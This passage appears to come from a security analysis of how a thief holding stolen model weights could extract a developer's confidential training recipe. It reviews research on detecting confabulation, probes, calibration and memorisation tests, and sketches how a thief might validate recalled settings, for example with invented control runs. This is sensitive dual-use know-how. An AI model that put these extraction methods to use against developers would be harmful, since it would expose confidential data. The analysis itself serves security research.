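The case shows that a model's weights can hold a confidential account of how its developer shapes it, in enough detail for an outsider to recover most of the account. Weiss did this without access to the weights, so a thief who has them should be able to do at least as well with a similar document. Askell wrote that Claude had also clearly picked up a short detail, the staff's informal name for the text, "soul doc".

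But few internal documents are used so heavily in training. According to Anthropic's announcement of the full text, *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude also uses it to write more training data, some of which is meant to help the model learn and understand the document. If Anthropic used the earlier version similarly, Opus 4.5 was trained on the same ideas many times and in many forms. By contrast, a single run's learning rate might appear once, in a configuration file that nobody wanted the model to memorise.

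A thief who recovered an entire design document could compare copies as Weiss did, but for a list of separate settings, agreement between copies would be much weaker evidence that the model had recalled them. Public confirmation settled the question for the character document, but a developer whose model had been stolen would have strong reason to stay silent.

### Keeping whatever works

Researchers already test ideas from papers, rumours and hunches with no guarantee that they will work, and keep what helps. A rival laboratory could treat a stolen model's statements the same way, since even an invented setting may work.

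The model's invented values may be better than ordinary guesses. If it has trained on hundreds of the developer's configuration files, the value it gives for an unrecorded run might still reflect the developer's experience.

This approach also makes imperfect tests of memory more useful, because an engineer needs them only to decide what to try first. In the example with 20 correct answers out of 100, the test accepted 26 answers, of which 18 were correct. An intelligence analyst who reported all 26 as facts would be wrong eight times. An engineer who tried all 26 would test eight false answers, but would skip 72 other false ones and miss only two correct ones.

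The best evidence that inexact recall can be useful comes from training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied the examples that developers use to teach a model skills such as mathematics and following instructions. The choice of these examples is an often valuable part of a developer's recipe. The researchers generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B, an open model, by prompting it with only the formatting that marks the start of a user's message. They then searched the 939,000 examples from one stage of the model's post-training for the closest match to each sample.

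Many samples were close copies in meaning but not in wording. Counting only near-exact text matches would have missed at least nine tenths of them. The researchers trained a base model on data extracted this way, and it recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. They did not have to establish which samples were genuine for the training to work.

The researchers needed the real dataset to show that the samples were copies, so they chose models whose developers had published their training data. A thief without that dataset could train on the samples but could not tell how closely they matched it.

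The result also applies better to training data than to training settings. In one example, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the correct answer, 5184, but changed the wrong options. Those changes are harmless for someone training a model to do arithmetic, because the question still determines the correct answer and the wrong options are arbitrary. A learning rate is more like one of the wrong options, because little else in the text determines it, but the thief wants the exact number. Training can also succeed despite many individual errors in a large dataset, while one bad learning rate can ruin a run.

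Because settings depend on each other, testing them one at a time can also mislead. If a thief combines a recalled learning rate with an invented batch size, the model may train badly, and the thief may discard the true value along with the false one. Ten doubtful settings can be kept or replaced in 1,024 combinations. Good engineers would not try them all, but the cost of experiments still limits how much uncertainty they can ignore.

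Whether a claim is recalled or invented matters most when it is about the developer's failures. Suppose the model's output says that the developer tried a data filtering method and dropped it because it made the model worse. If this is false and the thief believes it, the thief skips a useful method and never finds out. The only sure way to check is to run the experiment, which a record of the failure was supposed to make unnecessary. A list of failed attempts is therefore useful only to a thief who has some other reason to trust it.

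## Whether repeated answers and confidence signals show that something was remembered

Agreement between repeated answers is good evidence that a model remembers a long text, such as Claude's character document, but much weaker evidence that it remembers a single number, such as a learning rate. Researchers have developed precise measures of agreement and other signals of a model's confidence, but they have tested nearly all of them on public facts such as trivia.

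### Measuring agreement between answers

The best-known measure is *semantic entropy*, which reflects how much repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it into a general test for invented answers in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, building on earlier work by some of the same researchers.

The method has three steps. The tester first asks the model the same question several times, usually ten, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. A language model then sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "3e-4", "0.0003" and "the peak learning rate was 3e-4" form one group. Finally, the tester calculates

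semantic entropy = − Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c and the sum runs over all the groups. A tester who cannot see the model's token probabilities can use the share of answers in each group instead, which Farquhar and colleagues found works about as well.

Suppose a thief asks for a learning rate ten times, and seven answers give 3e-4, two give 2e-4 and one gives 1e-4. The three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, for a total entropy of about 0.80 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30. An even split between about 2.2 answers would also give 0.80, so the model favours 3e-4 but does not give it consistently. The formula does not include a cutoff above which to discard answers, so the thief still has to choose one.

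Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. Entropy calculated from the exact wording, without grouping answers by meaning, averaged 0.69.

Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to longer answers, such as a thief would get by asking for an account of a whole training run. They split a paragraph into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and asked the original model those questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with little written about them online, this worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. In one case, though, the grouping treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers, which made the model look uncertain about a date it had right. A thief would have the same problem if the model answered "3e-4" one time and "a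 few times 1e-4" the next.

Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. An invented learning rate that comes out the same every time falls outside this definition, and they acknowledge that semantic entropy isn't designed to catch such consistent errors.

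### Why a familiar number is weak evidence

Semantic entropy depends only on how the answers are split among different values, not on what those values are. If seven of the ten answers had been 2.73e-4 instead of 3e-4, with the other three unchanged, the result would still be 0.80. A model would be unlikely to repeat 2.73e-4 unless it had seen that value in training. But 3e-4 is the kind of round number that published recipes use, so a model that was never trained on any record of the run may repeat it simply because it is a likely way to finish a sentence about a learning rate.

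The closest experimental evidence comes from statements about people who do not exist. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) had GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models complete statements about people whose names came from a name generator. The models could not have stored any facts about these people. The researchers counted a prediction as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the statement. Each model still made more than 8,000 confident predictions.

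Some of these predictions were based on the name, such as South Korea for a Korean-sounding name. Others were based on the wording alone. A model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because the two phrases often occur together in its training data, whoever Adam Doe is. A model could invent a learning rate in the same way, completing "the peak learning rate was" with 3e-4 for any run. These models are small and old and could not decline to answer, so newer ones may do this less often.

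A model can also answer correctly by relying on surface cues. Earlier researchers collected 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and treated them as facts the model had stored. Saynova and colleagues found that the model probably relied on surface cues for 510 of them, and that 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them.

Good calibration does not solve this problem. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's confidence as the share of its sampled answers that had the most common meaning. For base models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, this confidence matched accuracy well. When about 70% of the answers to a question agreed, the most common answer was right about 70% of the time.

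Their explanation is that pretraining removes mistakes that are easy to correct. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it gave an answer a 70% probability, lowering that probability would reduce its prediction error, so training would tend to lower it. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it would give each answer.

In the example, 3e-4 doesn't necessarily have a 70% chance of being right, because calibration holds on average over a set of questions, and a model that is calibrated on trivia may not be calibrated on one developer's training runs. Calibration also concerns only whether an answer is correct, so it doesn't show whether the model remembered it. If 70% of comparable runs in the training data used 3e-4, a perfectly calibrated model that had never seen the run in question would give 3e-4 seven times out of ten. The thief would have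 learned the usual value, which they might have found in the published literature anyway.

### Wrong answers that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeats. They had the model answer each question with randomness turned off. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more answers to the same question with moderate randomness. They called the error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and *inconsistent* otherwise.

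They counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. As models improve, self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Current frontier models are much more capable than these nine but still make many factual errors. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark of factual recall, answers 68% of the questions correctly.

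Tan and colleagues then tested whether several signals could separate errors from correct answers in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and question set, they built one test whose errors were all inconsistent and another whose errors were all self-consistent. Both tests contained the same number of errors, so that a trained detector would have equally many examples of each kind.

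Besides semantic entropy, they tried three signals:

- *Token probability* is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. It works if the model gives its wrong answers lower probabilities than its right ones.
- *Self-assessment* shows the model a question with its own answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the model gives to "true".
- A *probe*, here a small neural network, reads the model's activations at the last token of the answer.

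The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models and two question sets.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-assessment | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, tested on the question set it was trained on | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, tested on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

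When errors are self-consistent, semantic entropy drops from one of the best signals to no better than guessing, and often worse. It can be worse because the repeated wrong answers agree perfectly by definition, while some correct answers vary a little and so look less reliable.

Part of this collapse comes from the test itself, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the answers agreed and then scored them by that agreement. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, examined this circularity in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three question sets. They drew three answers to each question and counted an error as repeated if at least two of the three matched. Using disagreement between the answers to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 for varied errors, but only 0.34 to 0.55 for repeated ones. They then measured how much the complete responses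 differed in wording and meaning, without using the calculation that had defined the groups. The AUROC gap between varied and repeated errors shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, but it remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set. Tan and colleagues' results for token probability and probes, which do not measure agreement, also fell. Repeated errors are therefore harder to detect in general, but by less than the semantic entropy figures suggest.

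Darshan and colleagues give the example of a model asked which sport Masahito Noto plays. It answered "baseball" three times, but he plays football. A guess based on his Japanese name would explain both the answer and its repetition better than a memory of him would.

Such errors made up between 16% and 77% of all errors, depending on the model and the question set. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, had 347 wrongly answered questions in common, but both repeated a wrong answer on only 67 of them. A thief therefore could not estimate the rate in a stolen model from another model's figures.

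How well filtering for agreement works depends on that rate. In a hypothetical case, a thief asks 100 questions, of which the model has stored the answers to 20 and gives them every time. It invents the other 80, and a quarter of those inventions never vary. Keeping only the answers that never vary removes 60 inventions, but half of the remaining 40 answers are invented. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) suggests handling persistent errors by filtering the training data or checking answers against outside knowledge, but a thief who wants to verify a secret can't do either.

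### Confidence after post-training

The copy of a model that serves users has normally been through post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, breaks the calibration they observed in base models. Having the model reason step by step before it answers also breaks calibration. This fits their theory, because the model then cannot predict its answer in advance.

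*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions, which had been trained further to follow users' requests. On 22,267 factual questions, the instruction-tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95% as the base models did. In Qwen3-8B, the number of these answers rose from 50 to 1,768.

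By their counts, if a thief accepted only answers above the 95% threshold, 3 to 4% of the accepted answers would be wrong with the base models and 11 to 26% with the instruction-tuned versions. But the same threshold would discard at least three quarters of the base models' correct answers.

Sampling again did not expose most of these errors. Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers for each high-confidence error, and in 68% of cases the instruction-tuned models kept giving the same false name. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the instruction-tuned ones. Farquhar and colleagues also used instruction-tuned models but got an average of 0.79. Post-training evidently affects semantic entropy differently depending on the models and the questions, so its performance on a stolen model cannot be predicted from either figure.

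The chat format explains only part of the overconfidence. Three instruction-tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many high-confidence errors as their base versions when Huang and colleagues gave both the same plain prompts. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also reports that instruction tuning is the main cause and that chat formatting adds to it. A thief who also obtained a checkpoint from before post-training would probably get more trustworthy probabilities from it.

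A thief can also simply ask the model how sure it is. Results from recent frontier models are mixed:

- In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of models that answer questions as agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.
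- *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, and that more reasoning generally helped. Newer models were not always better. On questions with unknowable answers, strong models reported the lowest confidence the test allowed, 25%, even though their guesses were right more often than that.
- *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the judgements of the newest commercial models matched their stated confidence better than those of earlier models. The task was to judge whether one text was faithful to another, which does not depend on recalling anything.

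A badly calibrated model may still rank its answers usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of resolving each of a set of open geometry conjectures, then had it try 87 of them. Its estimates were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures it resolved. A ranking like this could help a thief decide which training details to try first, but the thief would need claims with known answers to measure how often the model is right when it states 90% confidence.

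### What a probe detects

Probes did better than the other signals on self-consistent errors. They may detect something closer to memory than to truth, as *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues. That would help a thief separate recall from invention, but the paper's results show where the method fails.

Researchers gave 12,293 factual questions to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and sorted the wrong answers into two kinds. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model writes its answer. If this changed the model's output more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error *associated*, because it relied on something the model had stored about the subject. Otherwise they called it *unassociated*. For example, answering that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is an associated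 error, since he has well-documented ties to the city. If a model has stored nothing about Brenda Johnston, answering that she was born in Portland is an unassociated error.

The best probe separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93 in Llama and 0.92 in Mistral. For associated errors, the AUROC fell to 0.69 and 0.63. When token probability was used instead in Llama, the AUROC was 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones, which is no better than guessing.

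If a stolen model has stored nothing about a run and answers 3e-4 by default, its answer does not depend on the run's name. The answer would resemble an unassociated error, and a probe might detect it even if the model repeats it every time. Experiments by Saynova and colleagues offer some support for this. Exact recall relied more on a model's middle layers, while guesses and answers based on surface cues relied more on late layers. These results are averages over many answers and do not show that anyone could classify a single answer.

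The case is harder when a model has stored a lot about the run but not its learning rate, or has stored the learning rate of a smaller experiment with a similar name. The model may then answer with a real number from the developer's files that belongs to a different run. A probe would probably classify that answer as recalled, because the model did retrieve something it had stored.

In Cheang and colleagues' data, 94% of all answers about the least popular subjects, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages, were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated ones. For the most popular subjects, the shares were 34% and 14%. A thief might therefore find inventions easiest to spot in answers about obscure experiments, and harder to spot in answers about the developer's main models, which many internal documents would discuss.

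### From public facts to private ones

The known answers that a thief could use to train a probe are mostly public facts, and studies disagree on how well probes work on material unlike their training examples. When Tan and colleagues moved their probes between trivia and science questions, performance dropped little on inconsistent errors but more on self-consistent ones. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports much larger failures, with both probes and more elaborate detectors performing close to chance outside their training data, even when the new questions had a similar format.

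*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) may help explain why. It found that correct and false answers differ mainly by a shift in the average activations, which a linear probe can detect. But the direction of the shift differs between subject areas, so a probe needs new examples for each area. A few examples are enough, which would help a thief who had some confirmed private details from another source, such as a leaked document or a former employee, but a thief with only the weights has no confirmed examples.

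A private recipe differs from public facts in how often the training data stated it and in the type of answer, which is a number or setting instead of a name. The probe's training labels also mark which answers are correct, while the thief wants to know which ones the model recalled. If the probe rejected true details for any of these reasons, the thief would not notice, because measuring the probe's error rate on private details requires private details with known answers.

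### Why a second model cannot confirm a secret

Different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. Tan and colleagues used this to improve their probes by having a second model read the first model's answer, training another probe on the second model's activations, and combining the two probes' scores. On self-consistent errors, the AUROC rose to between 0.81 and 0.93 when they trained and tested on the same question set.

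This works for trivia because the second model has probably learned many of the same public facts. But no outside model was trained on the developer's internal files. It might reject a learning rate of 30 as absurd, but it couldn't distinguish a true 3e-4 from an invented 2e-4. It might even mislead the thief, because it would rate a conventional setting as more plausible than an unusual one, and the unusual settings that turned out to work are the ones most worth stealing.

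Some of Tan and colleagues' results suggest that general plausibility already affects probe scores. In one test, a probe on the model that wrote the answers had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on a different model with less than half as many parameters (3 billion) scored 0.813 by itself. The smaller model may have stored many of the same facts, but both probes may also partly detect what a correct answer usually looks like.

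*Grounding Probes* (2026) obtained a similar result in a different setting, where a system retrieves documents and a model answers from them. Probes on a second model that read the response detected whether the response was grounded in those documents, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89. The documents determine which answers count as grounded. For a stolen recipe, the equivalent is the developer's own record, which the thief does not have. A second model is more useful as a baseline for what a model would answer without the secret than as a check on whether the answer is true.

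### Gradients and the problem of rare facts

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, designed a test for confident, repeated errors. They treat a model's prediction error for a given answer as the height of a landscape, where training moves the weights to a low point. Small changes to the weights barely raise the error in a wide valley but raise it steeply in a narrow one. They propose that facts a model learned from many different contexts lie in wide valleys, while confident errors lie in narrow ones because the model picked them up from sparse or noisy patterns.

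Measuring the width directly would take too much computing power, so they disturb the question instead. They take the model's most likely answer and pick out the key name in it. They then calculate the gradient for that name in the model's last block of layers. Next, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the question inside the model and calculate the gradient again. The score is

S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

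where g is the original gradient, ‖g‖ is its size and g′ is the gradient after the noise. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. With an original gradient of size 2, for instance, a cosine of 0.95 gives a score of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.2 gives 1.6. A high score suggests an error.

To test this on repeated errors, they drew five answers to each question and kept only the questions on which the answers largely agreed. Across two Llama models and three question sets, the score had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. It had the highest AUROC in all six cases, though once by only half a percentage point. They also measured the steepness directly for 50 facts and 50 repeated errors, and found it was on average 2.5 times as great for the errors.

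The evidence is weaker than it looks from those figures. When Liew and colleagues tested their method on errors of all kinds, it beat every alternative in all 12 cases if they graded answers by similarity of meaning, but in only six if they graded by shared words. Their proof also covers only small disturbances, while their default noise was roughly 8 to 47 times as large as the original representation of the question. They take the stable results as a sign that the valleys differ on a large scale, which may be right, but their proof does not establish it.

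Another limitation is that the method relies on names, and a learning rate is not a name. This looks fixable, because the method still worked when a language model picked out the key part of the answer.

A more serious problem for a thief is that the method treats brittle memorisation as a sign of error. A true setting that appeared once or twice in the developer's files may be stored in just that way. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that a model often learns rare facts by rote, which can produce the same narrow valleys, so their method may flag such facts as false. They consider this caution desirable in high-stakes uses, but it is a drawback for a thief, who is looking for facts that few documents contain.

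The score could even rank answers in the wrong order. Hundreds of papers might support 3e-4 as a typical learning rate, so a model that falls back on it may do so from a wide valley and get a low score. A true value of 2.73e-4 from a single configuration file could get a high score. Liew and colleagues sorted their test answers by correctness rather than by how often the training data had stated them, so their results do not show how often this would happen. Treating high scores as a sign of memory would not help, because the thief would then accept entrenched errors along with the rare true details.

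## Comparing the answers with ones the model cannot have remembered

Token probabilities, semantic entropy and gradients all reflect how readily a model gives an answer. A model may answer readily because it memorised the answer or because the answer was easy to predict. To separate these cases, researchers who study memorisation take the same measurement on text that the model cannot have seen in training. If the suspected memory scores no higher than the unseen text, its score is not evidence of memorisation.

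### Why a high probability is not enough

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with two phrases. Any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Similarly, a familiar learning rate such as 3e-4 can get a high probability even if it was not in the model's training data.

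They therefore compared a secret only with alternatives of the same form. They added a sentence that gave 281265017 as a random number to a model's training text, then ranked the possible nine-digit numbers by how probable the trained model found them in that sentence. The inserted number came first. They call their measure *exposure*:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

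The inserted number ranked first among a billion candidates, which gives an exposure of about 30 bits. The next most probable numbers were mostly small variations on it. The closest, 281265117, was only about 15 times less probable, so a thief who tested it would have found it far more probable than almost every other number, even though it was wrong.

### From unusual probabilities to a cutoff

A thief usually has no list of possible secrets and has to start from what the model writes. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) did the same with OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated three sets of 200,000 samples: one with ordinary sampling, one with extra randomness at the start, and one that began with snippets of web text. They ranked each set in six ways and inspected 100 of the top 1,000 samples from each ranking.

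When samples were ranked by GPT-2's own probability, only 9% of the inspected samples from ordinary sampling were memorised, and only 3% of those generated with extra randomness. Many of the others just repeated one phrase. Selecting samples whose probability was unexpectedly high compared with a second measure worked much better. This measure came from a tool such as a smaller version of GPT-2 or zlib, a standard file-compression program that shrinks repetitive text well. With zlib, the memorised shares rose to 59% and 46%, and reached 67% for samples that began with web text.

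"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" reports 604 confirmed memorised samples among the 1,800 inspected. Thirty of these contained configuration files, the kind of document that records a learning rate. GPT-2's creators made the final check by searching the training data for the samples. A thief can rank a stolen model's outputs in the same way, but has no one who can check them against the training data.

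Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, improved the measurement itself. The usual method gives a model the start of a training passage, takes the most probable token at each step, and checks whether the result matches the rest of the passage. In one of their examples, the open model Pythia 12B got 36 tokens right and then left the passage, because the correct next token was only its second choice. With ordinary random sampling, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole 50-token continuation. A tester can calculate this chance q in a single pass, by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. The number of attempts n that gives a probability p of seeing the passage at least once is then

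n ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

For q = 16.2%, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no general limit for what counts as extractable. They note that someone who extracts a credit card number after several attempts can often check elsewhere whether it is valid. A thief who extracts a learning rate has no similar way to check it.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) did need a cutoff. The study tested 200 books on 14 models and counted a 50-token passage as memorised if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it when given the preceding 50 tokens. This cutoff is stricter than it sounds, because reaching it takes an average probability of about 87% per token.

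They checked the cutoff in two ways. First, they tested Phi 4, whose training did not include whole copyrighted books, on a book from Llama's training data. Only famous quotations passed, and Phi 4 had probably seen those elsewhere. Second, they tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained, and only copyright notices and popular quotations passed. In one new novel, the most probable of the other passages had a chance of about 1 in 10 quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the cutoff. The cutoff was clearly safe for books but much stricter than necessary, and the method did not show where to set it for other kinds of text.

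### The matched comparison

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, turned such checks into a test that sets the cutoff from the data. The text under test is the *candidate*. The tester compares it with *matched controls*, which are texts of the same source, format and length that the model cannot have seen. Each text gets a *score* for how readily the model produces it, usually its probability. The tester has to fix the scoring procedure in advance and apply it identically to the candidate and the controls. With N controls, the candidate's *conformal p-value* is

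p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) ÷ (N + 1)

If there are 999 controls and three of them score at least as high as the candidate, p is 4/1000, or 0.4%. If the model never saw the candidate, the candidate is in effect one more control. It is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it would finish in the top four only 0.4% of the time.

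The tester also chooses a false-positive rate in advance and accepts the candidate if p is no higher than that rate. This is the same as setting a threshold on the score. At a rate of 1%, the candidate must score higher than the tenth-highest control, and the one in the example does. At 0.1%, it must score higher than all 999 controls, so the example candidate is rejected because at least one control matches or exceeds its score. A tester who wants a rate stricter than 1 in 1,000 needs more controls.

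The false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. With 999 controls and a chosen rate of 1%, the true rate for a particular set would usually fall between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

Anything other than memory that raises scores should also raise the controls' scores, and therefore the threshold. In an extreme case, Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, to repeat passages word for word. It succeeded for 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages from after its training. Someone who tested only the training passages might have mistaken copying for memory. A thief who asks "Was the peak learning rate 3e-4?" has a milder version of this problem, because the question itself makes 3e-4 a more probable answer.

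Failing the test is not evidence against memory, since a particular prompt may not bring out what the weights hold. The test limits how often it accepts text the model never saw, but not how often it misses text the model stored. In their main experiments, Cooper and colleagues prompted the model with the real text just before each passage. A thief would rarely have that text and would probably miss more of what the model stored.

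### Results on Wikipedia and on books

Cooper and colleagues tested the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data. Their controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated after the training cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and looked at the next 10 or 50.

| | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages that the model continued exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
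| False-positive rate from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability a passage must exceed at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The first two rows use the most probable token at each step. For 10-token continuations, about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives, produced because the text was predictable and not because the model remembered it. The other two rows use the probability of the whole continuation. A 10-token continuation had to be almost certain before it counted as evidence of memory, while a 50-token one needed a probability of only about 1 in 110,000. The longer continuations gave more evidence of memory even though the model reproduced them less often.

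Researchers paired four books from Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors. After removing quotations from older works, they took the highest score of any passage in each later book, rounded it up to the next power of ten, and used the result as the threshold for counting a passage as memorised. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost none of *Killer Instinct*, which was also in its training data. The thresholds do not come with a false-positive rate, because overlapping passages from one book are not independent samples.

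If a model has a 10⁻²¹ chance of producing a passage on each attempt, it would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Someone with the weights could still confirm that the model had memorised the passage, but only if they already had its text. A thief looking for a secret recipe has only the model's answers and their own guesses.

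### Controls for a training recipe

Using the model's own answers as candidates changes which controls are fair, because a model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, measured this effect on GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model, using five tests designed to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. On Wikipedia passages, the simplest test, which uses only the text's probability, had an AUROC of 0.66 when people had written the unseen texts. When GPT-Neo had written them, the AUROC fell to 0.24, which means the test usually rated the model's inventions as more like training data than the real training data.

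Most of the tests also gave wrong results on text from other language models. The exception, a test that adjusts for zlib compression, stayed above 0.5 on Wikipedia whichever model wrote the text. That adjustment would help little with a learning rate, which is too short to compress.

A thief would make the same mistake by using settings from recently published papers as controls. The model would not have been trained on those settings, but it would not have generated them either, so they would score low. A threshold based on those scores would be too low, and invented answers would pass as recalled. A fair control is an answer that the same model gives to the same kind of question about a training run that never happened.

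In a hypothetical case, the stolen model gives a probability of 96% to the answer that a run called Heron-4 had a peak learning rate of 2.73e-4. The thief makes up 999 run names in the same style, asks the same question about each, and records the probability of the most probable answer. If three of the invented runs get an answer with a probability of at least 96%, p is 0.4%, which is some evidence that the model contains information about Heron-4. If 300 do, p is about 30%, and the 96% is very little evidence. Many of the self-consistent errors that semantic entropy misses would fail this test, because a model that answers 3e-4 for every run it has no information about will give that answer just as confidently for the invented ones.

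Checking only how probable the model finds 2.73e-4 for the invented runs would bias the comparison toward the candidate, because the thief picked that value for Heron-4 on the basis that the model favoured it, and made no such selection for the controls. Similarly, a thief who tries 20 wordings of a question and keeps the most confident answer has to do the same for every invented run.

Passing the test would show that the model treats Heron-4 differently from runs that never existed. The model may have stored the learning rate, or it may have seen the name in many documents that never give the learning rate, and this familiarity could make it more confident in a guess. Like a probe, the test could also accept another run's learning rate or a planted claim. And if the thief learned the name from the model, the model may have invented the run.

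Poor controls can make the test too strict or too lenient. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained older text that the model had probably seen. Removing them raised the measured share of memorised passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate. An invented run that resembles a real one by chance would make a thief's test too strict in the same way. If the invented names look less natural than real ones, the model may answer less confidently or decline to answer, which would make the test too lenient. A thief could not easily tell which error had occurred.

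No published experiment has used invented training runs as controls, so there is no evidence of how many true details such a test would identify.

### A model that never saw the documents

Another baseline is a model that the developer's documents cannot have influenced, such as an open model from another company. The thief can divide the stolen model's probability for an answer by the other model's. If the stolen model gives 3e-4 a probability of 70% and the open model gives it 60%, the ratio is about 1.2, and general knowledge could explain the answer. If the probabilities for 2.73e-4 are 70% and 0.01%, the ratio is 7,000, and general knowledge is a poor explanation.

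This favours unusual settings. A developer that really used 3e-4 would leave almost no trace in the ratio.

The two baselines also show different things. Suppose the developer uses 2.73e-4 for most of its runs, and the stolen model has learned this. Its answer for Heron-4 would differ from that of an open model, which has no particular tendency to give that number, but would match its own answers for invented runs. The thief would have learned nothing specific about Heron-4 but would have found one of the developer's habits, which may be more useful.

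A large ratio can also come from differences between the two models in size, quality and the public text they learned from, rather than from memory. Cooper and colleagues' test works with any score, so a thief could also calculate the ratio for the invented runs and use those ratios to set the threshold.

### Short numbers and long passages

The number of possible values for a secret limits how much evidence a ranking can give. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) measures exposure for four-digit codes by scoring all 10,000 possible values. This can show that the model gives the true code a slightly higher probability even when it never writes it. The highest possible exposure for these codes is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. For ten plausible learning rates, the maximum is about 3.3 bits. For whether a run diverged, it is one bit, which a random guess would reach half the time.

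Learning rates are weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because the researchers picked the codes at random, whereas a model is more likely to give some learning rates than others even before it is trained on any of the developer's files.

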